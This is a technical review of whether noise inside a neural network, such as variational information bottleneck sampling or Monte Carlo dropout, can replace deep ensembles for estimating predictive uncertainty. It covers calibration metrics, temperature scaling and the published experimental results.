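# Whether noise inside a neural network can replace an ensemble of networks for estimating predictive uncertainty

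## Predictive uncertainty, calibration and ensembles

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training fits to examples. A network that classifies images outputs a probability for each possible label. These probabilities are the usual way to express predictive uncertainty, meaning how unsure the model should be about its output for a given input. People use them to decide when to rely on a model. For example, a radiologist might take a second look at every scan that the model labels with less than 95% probability. This helps only if the model tends to give lower probabilities to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

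Single networks often give misleading probabilities. One remedy is a deep ensemble, in which the user averages the predictions of several networks trained independently from different random starting weights. Where the networks disagree, the average is less confident than the most confident network. In their July 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard. However, five networks need about five times as much computation and storage as one. A less demanding alternative is to train a single network with randomness inside it and run it several times on each input. The spread of its answers then stands in for the disagreement among an ensemble's networks. Researchers disagree on whether this spread measures the same thing.

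### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(class k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the classes in the same order but changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The network's confidence therefore depends on the scale of its logits, and the softmax does not ensure that this confidence matches how often the network is right.

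Training has to make a network's confidence match its accuracy. Most classifiers train on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known explanation of why this is not enough. Once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence, and the extra confidence carries over to new examples, some of which it gets wrong. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on them rose.

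Confidence can also be high on out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, and it gave its top-ranked digit 91% probability on average. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) traces part of the problem to the rectified linear unit, the standard building block of such networks. A network of these units is piecewise linear, so its logits typically keep growing with distance far from the data, and the softmax turns them into near-certain predictions.

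### Calibration, log loss and AUROC

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies: of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

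ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and are right 90% of the time, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.70 and are right 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 7%. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.9% for a much smaller and less accurate network of an older design.

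Newer image models err in the other direction, toward underconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this on familiar images in networks such as ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, which had far more pretraining than the networks of 2017. ConvNeXt correctly classified 86.2% of the images in ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, but had an ECE of 9.4%, mostly because its confidence was too low. A method that softens predictions, as averaging tends to, would make this error worse. Ensembles may therefore not help these models as they helped older, overconfident ones.

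A model can easily have low ECE without being useful. With ten equally common classes, a model that assigns 10% to every class on every input is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions give no information about which class an input belongs to. Log loss penalizes this model by 2.3 on every example. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities equal the true ones, so it rewards both calibration and informativeness.

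Tests on out-of-distribution inputs usually measure how well an uncertainty score, such as the entropy of the prediction or one minus the top probability, separates them from familiar inputs. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, not on the scores' absolute values. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network reached an AUROC of 90% on random noise, despite an average confidence of 91% on that noise, because it was even more confident on real digits.

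Some tests leave limited room for improvement. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collected published AUROC scores. In one comparison, which used CIFAR-10 photographs as familiar inputs and pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar ones, a single network scored 90.6% and an ensemble 93.3%. In another, which covered many pairs of datasets, the single network scored 72.6%, the ensemble 72.8% and Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off units at test time, 73.5%. A difference of a few points on one pair of datasets is therefore weak evidence for any method.

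### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to correct a miscalibrated network is to divide all its logits by a single constant, the temperature T, before applying the softmax. A temperature above 1 softens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Practitioners choose T by minimising log loss on labelled examples kept out of training. Dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. They also showed that the fitting problem is convex, so it has no false minima. The fit can still go wrong if the held-out set is so small that the network classifies all of it correctly, since the optimal temperature is then zero and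 the corrected network assigns a probability of 1 to its top class for every input.

Temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence with a single constant, cut the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. For ConvNeXt, whose predictions needed sharpening, Hekler and colleagues measured a drop from 9.4% to 1.6%. Any comparison between a single network and an ensemble has to account for this, because part of the ensemble's advantage may be a correction that temperature scaling could have made to the single network.

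Temperature scaling stretches or shrinks every prediction by the same factor, whether or not the image resembles the training data. Hekler and colleagues also tested the EVA model on artificially corrupted photographs. At the two most severe levels of corruption, its ECE was 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points higher with temperature scaling than without correction. Methods that estimate uncertainty separately for each input are meant to help in these conditions.

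### The deep ensemble recipe

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed the four-step version of ensembling that later work uses as its reference.

1. Choose a network design and a training loss that is a proper scoring rule, such as log loss.
2. Make M copies of the network and give each its own random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
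3. Train every copy on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order for each. The copies exchange no information, so they can train in parallel.
4. For a new input x, run all M networks and average their probabilities: p̄(y|x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y|x).

The original method optionally included adversarial training, which adds slightly altered training examples that are harder for the network. This helped on some datasets but not others. *probly* (2026), a software library for benchmarking such methods, follows the same basic procedure with M = 10, and its networks differ because they use random starting weights and random batches of data.

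It is a little surprising that this produces enough variety, since all the copies see the same examples. Bagging, an older method, trains each member on a random resample of the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried it and got worse results. They attributed this to deep networks performing worse with less data, since a resample contains on average only 63% of the distinct examples.

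The log loss of an ensemble's averaged prediction can never exceed the average log loss of its members, because the negative logarithm is a convex function. If three networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.03, while the averaged probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. This bound holds for any set of predictions, whatever their source, but it does not guarantee that the averaged prediction beats the best member.

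On ImageNet the gains were substantial and came early:

| Networks averaged | Classification error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Increasing the ensemble from one network to five gave nearly 90% of the improvement in log loss that came from increasing it to ten. These 2016 results are for a network that is now old, without temperature scaling.

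An ensemble of M networks takes M times the training computation, storage and computation per prediction of a single network. A single network with internal noise avoids the extra training and storage, but not necessarily the extra computation per prediction. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Monte Carlo dropout needs one full run of the network per sample. If the noise enters only near the end of the network, however, the layers before that point need to run just once per input. How attractive the substitution looks depends on which of these resources is most limited. The saving in training is decisive for someone who has barely enough computation for one training run, whereas a company serving a small model to millions of users may care mostly about the computation per prediction.

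### Ambiguity and ignorance

A model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons, which an ensemble is supposed to help distinguish. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate both with handwritten digits. If a digit looks halfway between a 1 and a 4, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because only the writer could say which it is. If a 4 is written as a Roman numeral, a person can read it easily, but a network that was never trained on Roman numerals cannot, so the uncertainty is epistemic.

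The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. An ambiguous scrawl has to be checked with the writer, while a new notation calls for collecting examples of it and retraining. A single ordinary network doesn't show which response is needed because, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains, its output probabilities capture aleatoric uncertainty but not epistemic. If it assigns 50% to each of two classes, it may have learned that such inputs are equally likely to belong to either, or it may have produced those numbers by chance.

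With several networks one can check whether they agree. The standard way to put a number on this uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p ln p, which measures how spread out a distribution is. In units called nats, entropy is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, for an even split between two classes. The total uncertainty of an ensemble is the entropy of its averaged prediction, and it divides exactly into two parts:

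H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + disagreement

The first part, the average entropy of the members' individual predictions, counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder counts as epistemic uncertainty. It equals the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of ensemble member, which is how much learning which member made the prediction would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. It also equals the average divergence of the members' distributions from their mean.

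If three networks give a class probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, with one other class possible, their average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. The networks' own entropies are 0.325, 0.693 and 0.325, which average 0.448, so the disagreement is the difference, 0.245. If all three networks instead give 0.5, the average and the total are unchanged, but the networks' own entropies also average 0.693, so the disagreement is zero. The averaged prediction is therefore not enough to distinguish the two cases, although the networks disagree only in the first.

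Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, tested whether the split is useful. They drew 750 points from a curve with varying levels of noise, with many points in three regions and few in between. They then fitted a model that keeps a probability distribution over its weights. The epistemic part was correctly high where data were scarce. Total uncertainty did not reliably identify those regions, because heavy noise raised it too.

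The split has known weaknesses. If three networks assign one of two classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, their predictions differ on which class is more likely, yet the measured disagreement is only 0.013 nats. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this as a general tendency to understate epistemic uncertainty when the members' predictions are diffuse but distinct. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) calls the split the most widely used one but does not use it, citing among other reasons a 2025 finding that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty drop to near-random performance when the data contain real ambiguity.

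Disagreement also depends on what counts as a member of the ensemble. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that someone who deploys the ensemble as a single predictor should treat the disagreement as part of that predictor's ordinary entropy. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2025) trained 24 image networks, sorted them into groups and treated each group's average as one member. Larger groups produced less measured disagreement on unfamiliar images, although the 24 networks and their overall average had not changed. Widening the individual networks also reduced disagreement. In small digit classifiers made up to 128 times wider, average disagreement on pictures of clothing fell from 0.228 to 0.110, while accuracy on digits stayed at about 98%. The wider networks were slightly better at ranking clothing as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 84.8% against 82.4%. Low disagreement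 therefore need not mean a bad uncertainty estimate, and its raw size is a poor basis for comparing methods.

### Noise inside the network

A stochastic representation is a hidden layer, one between input and output, whose values come from a random draw. An ordinary network computes the same hidden values every time it sees the same input. A stochastic one computes a distribution, draws values z from it, and passes them on to the later layers, which turn them into probabilities p(y|z). One can arrange this by switching units off at random, or by encoding each input as a distribution over codes, as in the variational information bottleneck, which also penalises the information that the codes carry. Running the network S times and averaging gives

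p̄(y|x) = (1/S) Σₛ p(y|zₛ)

This has the same form as the deep ensemble average, with noise samples in place of separate networks. The collection of predictions is called an implicit ensemble, in contrast to an explicit ensemble of separately stored models.

Sampling from a model's output is different from sampling noise inside the network. If a classifier gives a class 70% probability, about 700 of 1,000 labels drawn at random from that prediction will be that class, which adds no information beyond the 70%. Language models routinely sample this way, choosing each next word or word fragment at random from the model's probabilities, with a temperature setting that controls how random the choice is. Sampling is useful there because nobody can directly read the model's distribution over whole answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that in language models without later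 fine-tuning, the frequency of a given meaning among sampled answers is a well-calibrated estimate of the probability that it is correct. But the sampling only reveals a distribution that one fixed model already had. With a stochastic representation, the probabilities themselves change from run to run, so the entropy split can separate disagreement between runs from the uncertainty within each run.

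A noisy network's total uncertainty divides in the same way. Suppose a network's single hidden value comes out as 2.2, 0 and −2.2 on three runs, and the output layer converts these into probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The total is 0.693 nats and the disagreement 0.245, just as for the three separate networks above. The dispute is about whether the spread reflects three solutions that the data leave open or one solution with noise added, and this can't be determined from the arithmetic.

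Supporters of the substitution argue that a network trained to predict through its own noise learns how much to spread its hidden values for each input, so averaging over the noise gives much of an ensemble's benefit while training only one network. Defenders of deep ensembles reply that noise only perturbs a single learned solution, and that only networks trained separately from different starting weights differ in ways that show where the model lacks knowledge. The most sceptical view is that the noise improves predictions by reducing overfitting during training, and that sampling it afterwards offers little beyond what a well-regularised, temperature-scaled network already provides.

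## The case for sampling a compressed representation

Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018) made the simplest form of the argument for an implicit ensemble in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*. They trained a classifier that turns each image into a probability distribution over short codes, and wrote that this randomness "induces an effective ensemble of decoder predictions". In an ordinary two-class classifier, the probability p also fixes the variance of the label at p(1 − p), whereas a random code lets p itself vary. To support the idea that averaging such predictions would help, they cited the finding by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues that ensembles of whole networks are well calibrated. Whether this analogy holds depends on how training affects the noise.

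### How training sets the noise

A variational information bottleneck (VIB) model has three parts. The encoder e(z|x) turns an input x into a distribution over codes z, usually a normal distribution whose mean and spread the network computes from x. The decoder q(y|z) turns a code into probabilities for the labels. The marginal m(z) is a single distribution that stands for the codes of all inputs together. For a training example with label y, the loss is

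loss = E[−ln q(y|z)] + β × KL(e(z|x) ‖ m(z)), with z drawn from e(z|x)

The first term is the ordinary log loss, averaged over the codes the encoder might draw. It is low when the decoder gives the right label a high probability for nearly all of these codes, which requires the codes of different classes to be far enough apart that noise rarely moves a code into another class's region. The second term is the rate, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of this input's code distribution from the marginal. The constant β sets the weight of the rate relative to the log loss.

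If the code is a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the marginal is a standard normal distribution, the rate in nats is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). An encoder that outputs the standard normal for every input has a rate of zero, but its codes contain no information about the input. A code with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 has a rate of 3.8 nats. Widening its standard deviation to 1 lowers the rate to 2.0 nats, so penalising the rate encourages the encoder to add noise.

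Only the rate penalty favours wide codes. With a linear decoder, the log loss is a convex function of the code, so adding noise around a given mean can only raise its average. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) found that as β, the weight on the rate penalty, approached zero, the noise shrank towards zero and the network became nearly deterministic. Noise also raises the loss most near a boundary between classes, where a small shift in the code changes the prediction most. The learned noise therefore need not be widest for the inputs that are hardest to classify, although the case for using it in place of an ensemble would be stronger if it were.

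The 2016 paper derived this loss from an older idea, the information bottleneck, which looks for a code that carries as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the input:

maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)

Computing either mutual information exactly is intractable for a deep network, so Alemi and colleagues replaced each with a bound. They substituted the decoder q(y|z) for the true distribution of labels given codes, which makes the average of ln q(y|z) plus the constant entropy of the labels a lower bound on I(Z;Y). Replacing the true overall distribution of codes with m(z) makes the average rate an upper bound on I(Z;X). Both bounds hold because a KL divergence is never negative. For training, they wrote the code as z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε, where ε is standard normal noise. The noise then does not depend on the network's weights, so one draw per example gives an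 unbiased gradient.

Without noise, gradient descent can't optimise the bottleneck objective. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, showed that in a noiseless network the objective is either infinite for almost every setting of the weights or piecewise constant, depending on the data and the activation function. They concluded that methods like VIB get their good results from the changes made to avoid this problem, such as adding noise, and not from the bottleneck principle itself. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) adds that VIB models often fix the marginal as a standard normal distribution, and that the resulting gap between the rate and the true mutual information acts as unintended extra regularisation. A good result from a VIB model is therefore weak evidence that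 compression caused it.

### Why the samples are cheap

The model classifies a new image by running the encoder once to get the image's code distribution, drawing a few dozen codes from it with fresh noise, running the decoder on each, and averaging the probabilities. Alemi and colleagues reported in 2018 that with a few dozen codes, the average varied surprisingly little.

The encoder, typically a deep convolutional network, does almost all of the computation. In their model, the decoder computed five sets of ten class scores from a three-number code, which takes about 150 multiplications. Decoding 32 codes therefore takes about 5,000 multiplications, whereas a convolutional network for images typically needs millions.

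Sampling takes little compute because, unlike the predictions of a deep ensemble, the samples all share one encoder and one decoder. But this also means that if the encoder maps an unfamiliar object to the middle of a familiar class, most of the samples will contain the same error.

### What averaging does to one prediction

Suppose the decoder turns a single score s into the probability of one of two classes, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and that for some image the code noise gives the score a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 3. Without sampling, the network would use the mean score and output 0.98. With sampling, a draw one standard deviation above the mean gives 0.999, a draw one standard deviation below gives 0.73, and a draw two standard deviations below gives 0.12. High draws barely raise the probability, because it cannot exceed 1, but low draws lower it a lot, so the average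 is about 0.87.

Temperature scaling can also produce 0.87, by dividing the mean score by a temperature of about 2.1, but that temperature would then apply to every image. If a second image also has a mean score of 4 but a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging gives a probability of about 0.98, as a temperature of 1.03 would. Sampling thus acts like a temperature that the network sets separately for each input. This is the method's most promising feature, since Hekler and colleagues found that a single fitted temperature can make calibration worse on corrupted images.

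The lower confidence is an improvement only if it is warranted. Averaging raises the log loss from 0.02 to 0.13 if the first image belongs to the favoured class, and lowers it from 4.02 to 2.07 if it does not. Over many such images, averaging helps only if the network classifies fewer than about 94% of them correctly. The encoder therefore has to assign wide noise to the right inputs, and only experiments can show whether it does.

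### The FashionMNIST experiment

In 2018, Alemi and colleagues tested this on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The encoder was a small wide residual network, a common convolutional design, which received a block of learned numbers along with each image. It output a normal distribution over three-dimensional codes, with full covariance. The marginal was a learned mixture of 200 such distributions, and the decoder was a mixture of five softmax classifiers. They also trained a deterministic baseline, in which the same kind of encoder fed its 128 output features directly into an ordinary softmax classifier. The bottleneck was the only regularisation they used, so the baseline had none.

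The VIB model compressed each image into three noisy numbers with almost no loss of accuracy, classifying 92.8% of test images correctly, compared with 92.9% for the baseline. Prediction entropy, used as the uncertainty score, separated wrong answers from right ones about equally well in both models, with an AUROC of 91.2% for VIB and 91.3% for the baseline. The paper's explanation is that if familiar images contained a clear signal of which answers were wrong, training would already have used it to correct them.

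The baseline and the VIB model did differ in calibration. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each confidence bin, with perfect calibration on the diagonal. With 20 bins, the baseline was overconfident and the VIB model was closer to the diagonal. This supports the claim that noise improves calibration, but the diagram did not include a baseline with a fitted temperature, and fitting that one constant might have worked as well.

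The paper then measured how well four scores separated FashionMNIST images from four kinds of out-of-distribution input. The scores were the entropy of the baseline's predictions, the same entropy after dividing the logits by a temperature of 100, the entropy of the VIB model's predictions, and the VIB rate.

| Unfamiliar images | Baseline entropy | Baseline entropy, temperature 100 | VIB entropy | VIB rate |
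|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.6% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 73.2% | 88.9% | 83.2% | 92.7% |
| Clothing flipped left to right | 66.0% | 67.8% | 65.7% | 68.7% |
| Clothing flipped upside down | 85.6% | 92.1% | 86.4% | 89.7% |

*Scores are AUROC.*

Averaging over codes raised the AUROC of the entropy score above the untreated baseline's by 10 points on digits and 3.5 points on random noise, but made almost no difference on the flipped clothes. Dividing the baseline's logits by 100 gave a higher AUROC than VIB entropy on all four test sets.

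A temperature that high makes every prediction almost uniform, so it is useless for calibration. It helps with detection, without noise or retraining, because the entropy of nearly equal probabilities depends almost entirely on how far apart the logits are. The score therefore mainly separates images that produce large logits from images that produce small ones.

The rate gave the best result on digits, 92.7%. It was also marginally the best of the four scores on clothes flipped left to right, although the baseline's top probability at temperature 100 reached 68.9% there. But the rate compares one input's code distribution with the marginal and doesn't depend on decoding any samples, so it isn't an ensemble quantity. The paper also tried the top probability and a joint likelihood of label and code, but it never measured the disagreement between samples, which is what the ensemble claim is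 about. It also didn't compare VIB with a deep ensemble or with Monte Carlo dropout. The experiment shows that a bottleneck can be useful for handling uncertainty without reducing accuracy, but it doesn't show that sampling one can replace an ensemble.

### The rate as a sign of unfamiliarity

The rate works as a detector because the learned marginal roughly describes where training images land in code space. An image whose code falls in an empty region has a high rate. The rate and disagreement can move in opposite directions. In the one-dimensional example above, widening the noise from 0.1 to 1 made the samples more varied but lowered the rate from 3.8 to 2.0 nats.

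The rate measures how unusual an image is, which makes it a useful complement to entropy. The VIB model classified one test image as a handbag with certainty but gave it a high rate, apparently because the handle was unusually long. Other images had a low rate but an evenly split prediction, meaning they looked like normal clothing on the border between two classes. An ordinary classifier's output probabilities do not separate these cases. As expected, the rate was worse than entropy at finding misclassified images, with an AUROC of 84.7% against 91.2%, because unusual images are not always hard to classify. In a related model with two-dimensional codes, two of the ten highest-rate images each showed two pairs of trousers, and the model classified both correctly.

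In *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification*, Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) later tested the idea on harder images and against a deep ensemble. They trained large residual networks on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, and measured how well each method separated these from pictures of house numbers and from the similar-looking photographs of CIFAR-100.

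| Method | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single deterministic network | 95.6% | 89.2% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 97.0% | 91.6% |
| VIB, marginal of one normal distribution | 90.6% | 74.6% |
| VIB, marginal of ten normal distributions | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| Distance Aware Bottleneck | 98.6% | 92.2% |

Both versions of VIB did worse than an ordinary network, so the FashionMNIST result did not hold here. Apostolopoulou and colleagues found that with ordinary gradient descent, the components of the ten-part marginal mixed images of different classes, so the marginal represented the training data poorly. Their method, the Distance Aware Bottleneck, replaces the marginal with a codebook of ten code distributions and alternates between updating the codebook and the network. An input's uncertainty is its expected divergence from the codebook entries.

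This repaired version of the rate slightly outperformed the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images. It also beat the entropy of the same model's predictions, which scored 96.4% on house numbers and 89.1% on CIFAR-100. The ensemble was still better on familiar images. Its accuracy was 96.6% against 95.9%, and it predicted its own errors better, with an AUROC of 95.1% against 93.0%. The codebook score needs one pass through the network and no sampling. The most successful method in this comparison that derives from the 2018 experiment therefore measures distance from the training data, so its success gives little support to the idea of an implicit ensemble.

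### One code against twelve

The most direct test of an implicit ensemble compares one sample with the average of many. The 2016 paper ran this test on the MNIST digits, using fully connected networks, a 256-dimensional code and a standard normal marginal. The best VIB model misclassified 1.13% of test digits, compared with 1.38% for the deterministic baseline and 1.34% for a network trained with dropout.

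Alemi and colleagues plotted the error across a range of β, once with a single code per image and once with an average over 12. Averaging helped at intermediate values. At small values the noise had almost vanished, so the samples hardly differed. Above roughly 0.01 the error rose sharply, because the codes no longer carried enough information to distinguish ten digits. The error was lowest roughly where the benefit of averaging disappeared. They found the same pattern with two-dimensional codes, and noted that a single sample is enough at good values of β. In separate tests with images altered to fool the network, setting the noise to zero after training made no noticeable difference.

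The best model gained little from sampling. This is consistent with the view that a bottleneck mainly guards against overfitting, and it counts against the claim that sampling acts as an ensemble, at least for accuracy. It is weaker evidence about calibration. In the worked example, averaging lowered the confidence from 0.98 to 0.87 without changing the predicted class, so a plot of error rates would show no difference. Testing the ensemble claim properly would require repeating the comparison with log loss or ECE instead of error.

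The paper also reported a larger experiment on ImageNet, in which a bottleneck took its input from the features of a network that others had already trained. With β at 0.01, accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 78.8% for a deterministic network on the same features and 80.4% for the original network. With the noise layer but no rate penalty, accuracy was only 78.9%, so the gain over the deterministic network depended on the penalty.

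### Calibration results since 2018

Choosing β is the main practical difficulty, since each value normally requires its own training run. *Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, Ono and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to train once and set β afterwards. It approximates the log-loss term with a quadratic function, for which the best encoder and decoder have a simple form. The network learns a function h(x) by minimising squared error against a fixed target for each class. For any β between 0 and 1, the code has mean √(1 − β) × h(x) and variance β in every direction, and a formula gives the decoder's weights. One can therefore tune β on held-out data, as one would tune a temperature.

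They compared calibration on four image datasets and one of heart rhythms, averaging 30 codes per input for the bottleneck methods. ECE, averaged over the five datasets, was as follows:

| Method | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 6.04% |
| Ordinary network with temperature scaling | 1.62% |
| Ordinary VIB, best β on held-out data | 1.72% |
| Flexible VIB with β = 0, so no noise | 4.43% |
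| Flexible VIB with tuned β | 1.02% |

Ordinary VIB was much better calibrated than the uncorrected network, as in 2018, but temperature scaling did slightly better on average and was ahead on all four image datasets. Ordinary VIB did better only on the heart rhythms, where temperature scaling increased the ECE from 2.56% to 3.20%. Flexible VIB beat temperature scaling on every dataset except FashionMNIST, and its average accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 92.1% for the ordinary network.

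The Flexible VIB result is good evidence for the method, but it says little about input-specific noise because the method's noise has the same variance for every input. In the two-class example, a constant standard deviation shrinks all scores by nearly the same factor, much as a single temperature does. Flexible VIB's advantage may come partly from training on squared error, which limits overconfidence. Kudo and colleagues did not compare it with the same squared-error network using temperature scaling instead of noise, or with a deep ensemble.

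*What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (Tavakoli and Bose, October 2026) helps to separate the effect of sampling from the effect of training with noise by comparing two ways of building a bottleneck model. The first was the usual VIB, with the whole network trained end to end for each compression budget. For the second, Tavakoli and Bose trained a convolutional classifier on log loss alone, froze it, and passed its ten output probabilities to a small compressor and decoder, which they trained separately for each budget. The eight budgets were values of the weight on the rate, from 0.005 (weak compression) to 0.5 (strong). They repeated everything ten times on four image datasets, with only 5,000 training images from each, and averaged five codes per prediction.

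Averaged over all datasets and budgets, the end-to-end models had a lower ECE, 5.1% against 8.6%, but lower accuracy, 57.3% against 65.6%. These averages include results under strong compression, where the end-to-end models collapsed. At the strongest compression setting, a model trained on all four datasets together was right only 12.6% of the time, barely better than guessing among ten classes. Its ECE was low only because it spread its probability almost evenly over the classes.

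The comparison is fairer at the weakest compression, where the two-stage models were only 1.6 points more accurate. Their ECE was still about 9–11%, against 3–4% for the end-to-end models, and their log loss was 0.12 nats higher. Both designs averaged the same number of noisy codes at test time, so sampling alone cannot explain the gap. The more likely cause is that the end-to-end encoders learned their features under noise and a rate penalty, while the two-stage compressor received probabilities from a network that had already become overconfident on a small training set. Tavakoli and Bose did not test temperature scaling, which might have removed much of that overconfidence.

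## Dropout and other noise in hidden units

The second argument for an implicit ensemble relies on the fact that changing a network's weights gives a different network. If random changes to the hidden units affect the output in the same way as random changes to the weights, each noisy run is a prediction from a different network, and several runs form an ensemble. Unlike the bottleneck, this approach needs no special design, because many networks already contain such noise for other reasons.

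### Dropout as a draw from many subnetworks

Dropout sets a random selection of hidden units to zero for each training example. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) presented it as a remedy for overfitting in networks that are too slow to train and average in large numbers. Zeroing a unit has the same effect as zeroing all its outgoing weights, so each selection of units amounts to a different set of weights. A network with n hidden units has 2ⁿ such subnetworks, or about 10³⁰¹ for a thousand units. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) described dropout as an efficient way to average networks, since almost every presentation of a training example uses a new network.

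These subnetworks are much less independent than the members of a deep ensemble, because they all share one set of weights, while ensemble members are trained separately and have their own. A hundred million presentations of training examples would cover at most 10⁸ of the 10³⁰¹ subnetworks, so, as *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) notes, each subnetwork is trained rarely if at all. A subnetwork that was never trained can still predict well, but only because its weights were useful in others.

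*An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) tested whether dropout actually works like an ensemble. One experiment kept dropout's random masks but changed the training procedure so that it no longer treated each subnetwork as a separate predictor. The resulting networks performed about as well as networks trained without dropout, so the noise alone did not produce the benefit. In another experiment, ensembles with the same masks but separate weights lacked a regularising effect that weight sharing seemed to provide. Both results concern classification accuracy, and neither shows that the subnetworks disagree more on inputs they are likely to misclassify.

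Standard practice at test time is to keep all units on instead of sampling, and to multiply each unit's outgoing weights by the probability that it was on during training. For a single softmax layer this gives exactly the normalised geometric mean of the subnetworks' predictions, and *Maxout Networks* (2013) extended the result to several linear layers. A deep ensemble uses the ordinary average instead, which can give a different answer. Suppose two equally likely subnetworks give one of two classes scores of 4 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 0.98 and 0.50. The ordinary average is 0.74, but the normalised geometric mean, which averages the scores first, is 0.88. The single scaled run is therefore more confident in this example, and because it produces only one prediction, it can't show how much the subnetworks disagree.

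### Monte Carlo dropout

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed keeping the noise on at test time:

1. Train a network with dropout and weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights.
2. For a new input, draw a random selection of units to switch off and run the network.
3. Repeat this T times with fresh selections.
4. Average the outputs, and use their spread as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

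For a classifier, the entropy split gives the disagreement between runs. For regression, where the output is a number, the predicted variance is the variance of the T outputs plus a constant 1/τ that represents noise in the data. The method works on any network already trained with dropout. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs for their plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

In one demonstration, a digit classifier received twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the last. It classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. For images in the middle of the sequence, the probability of the top class could vary between runs from almost 0 to almost 1, so a single run might well have classified an image as a 5 with high confidence.

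### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

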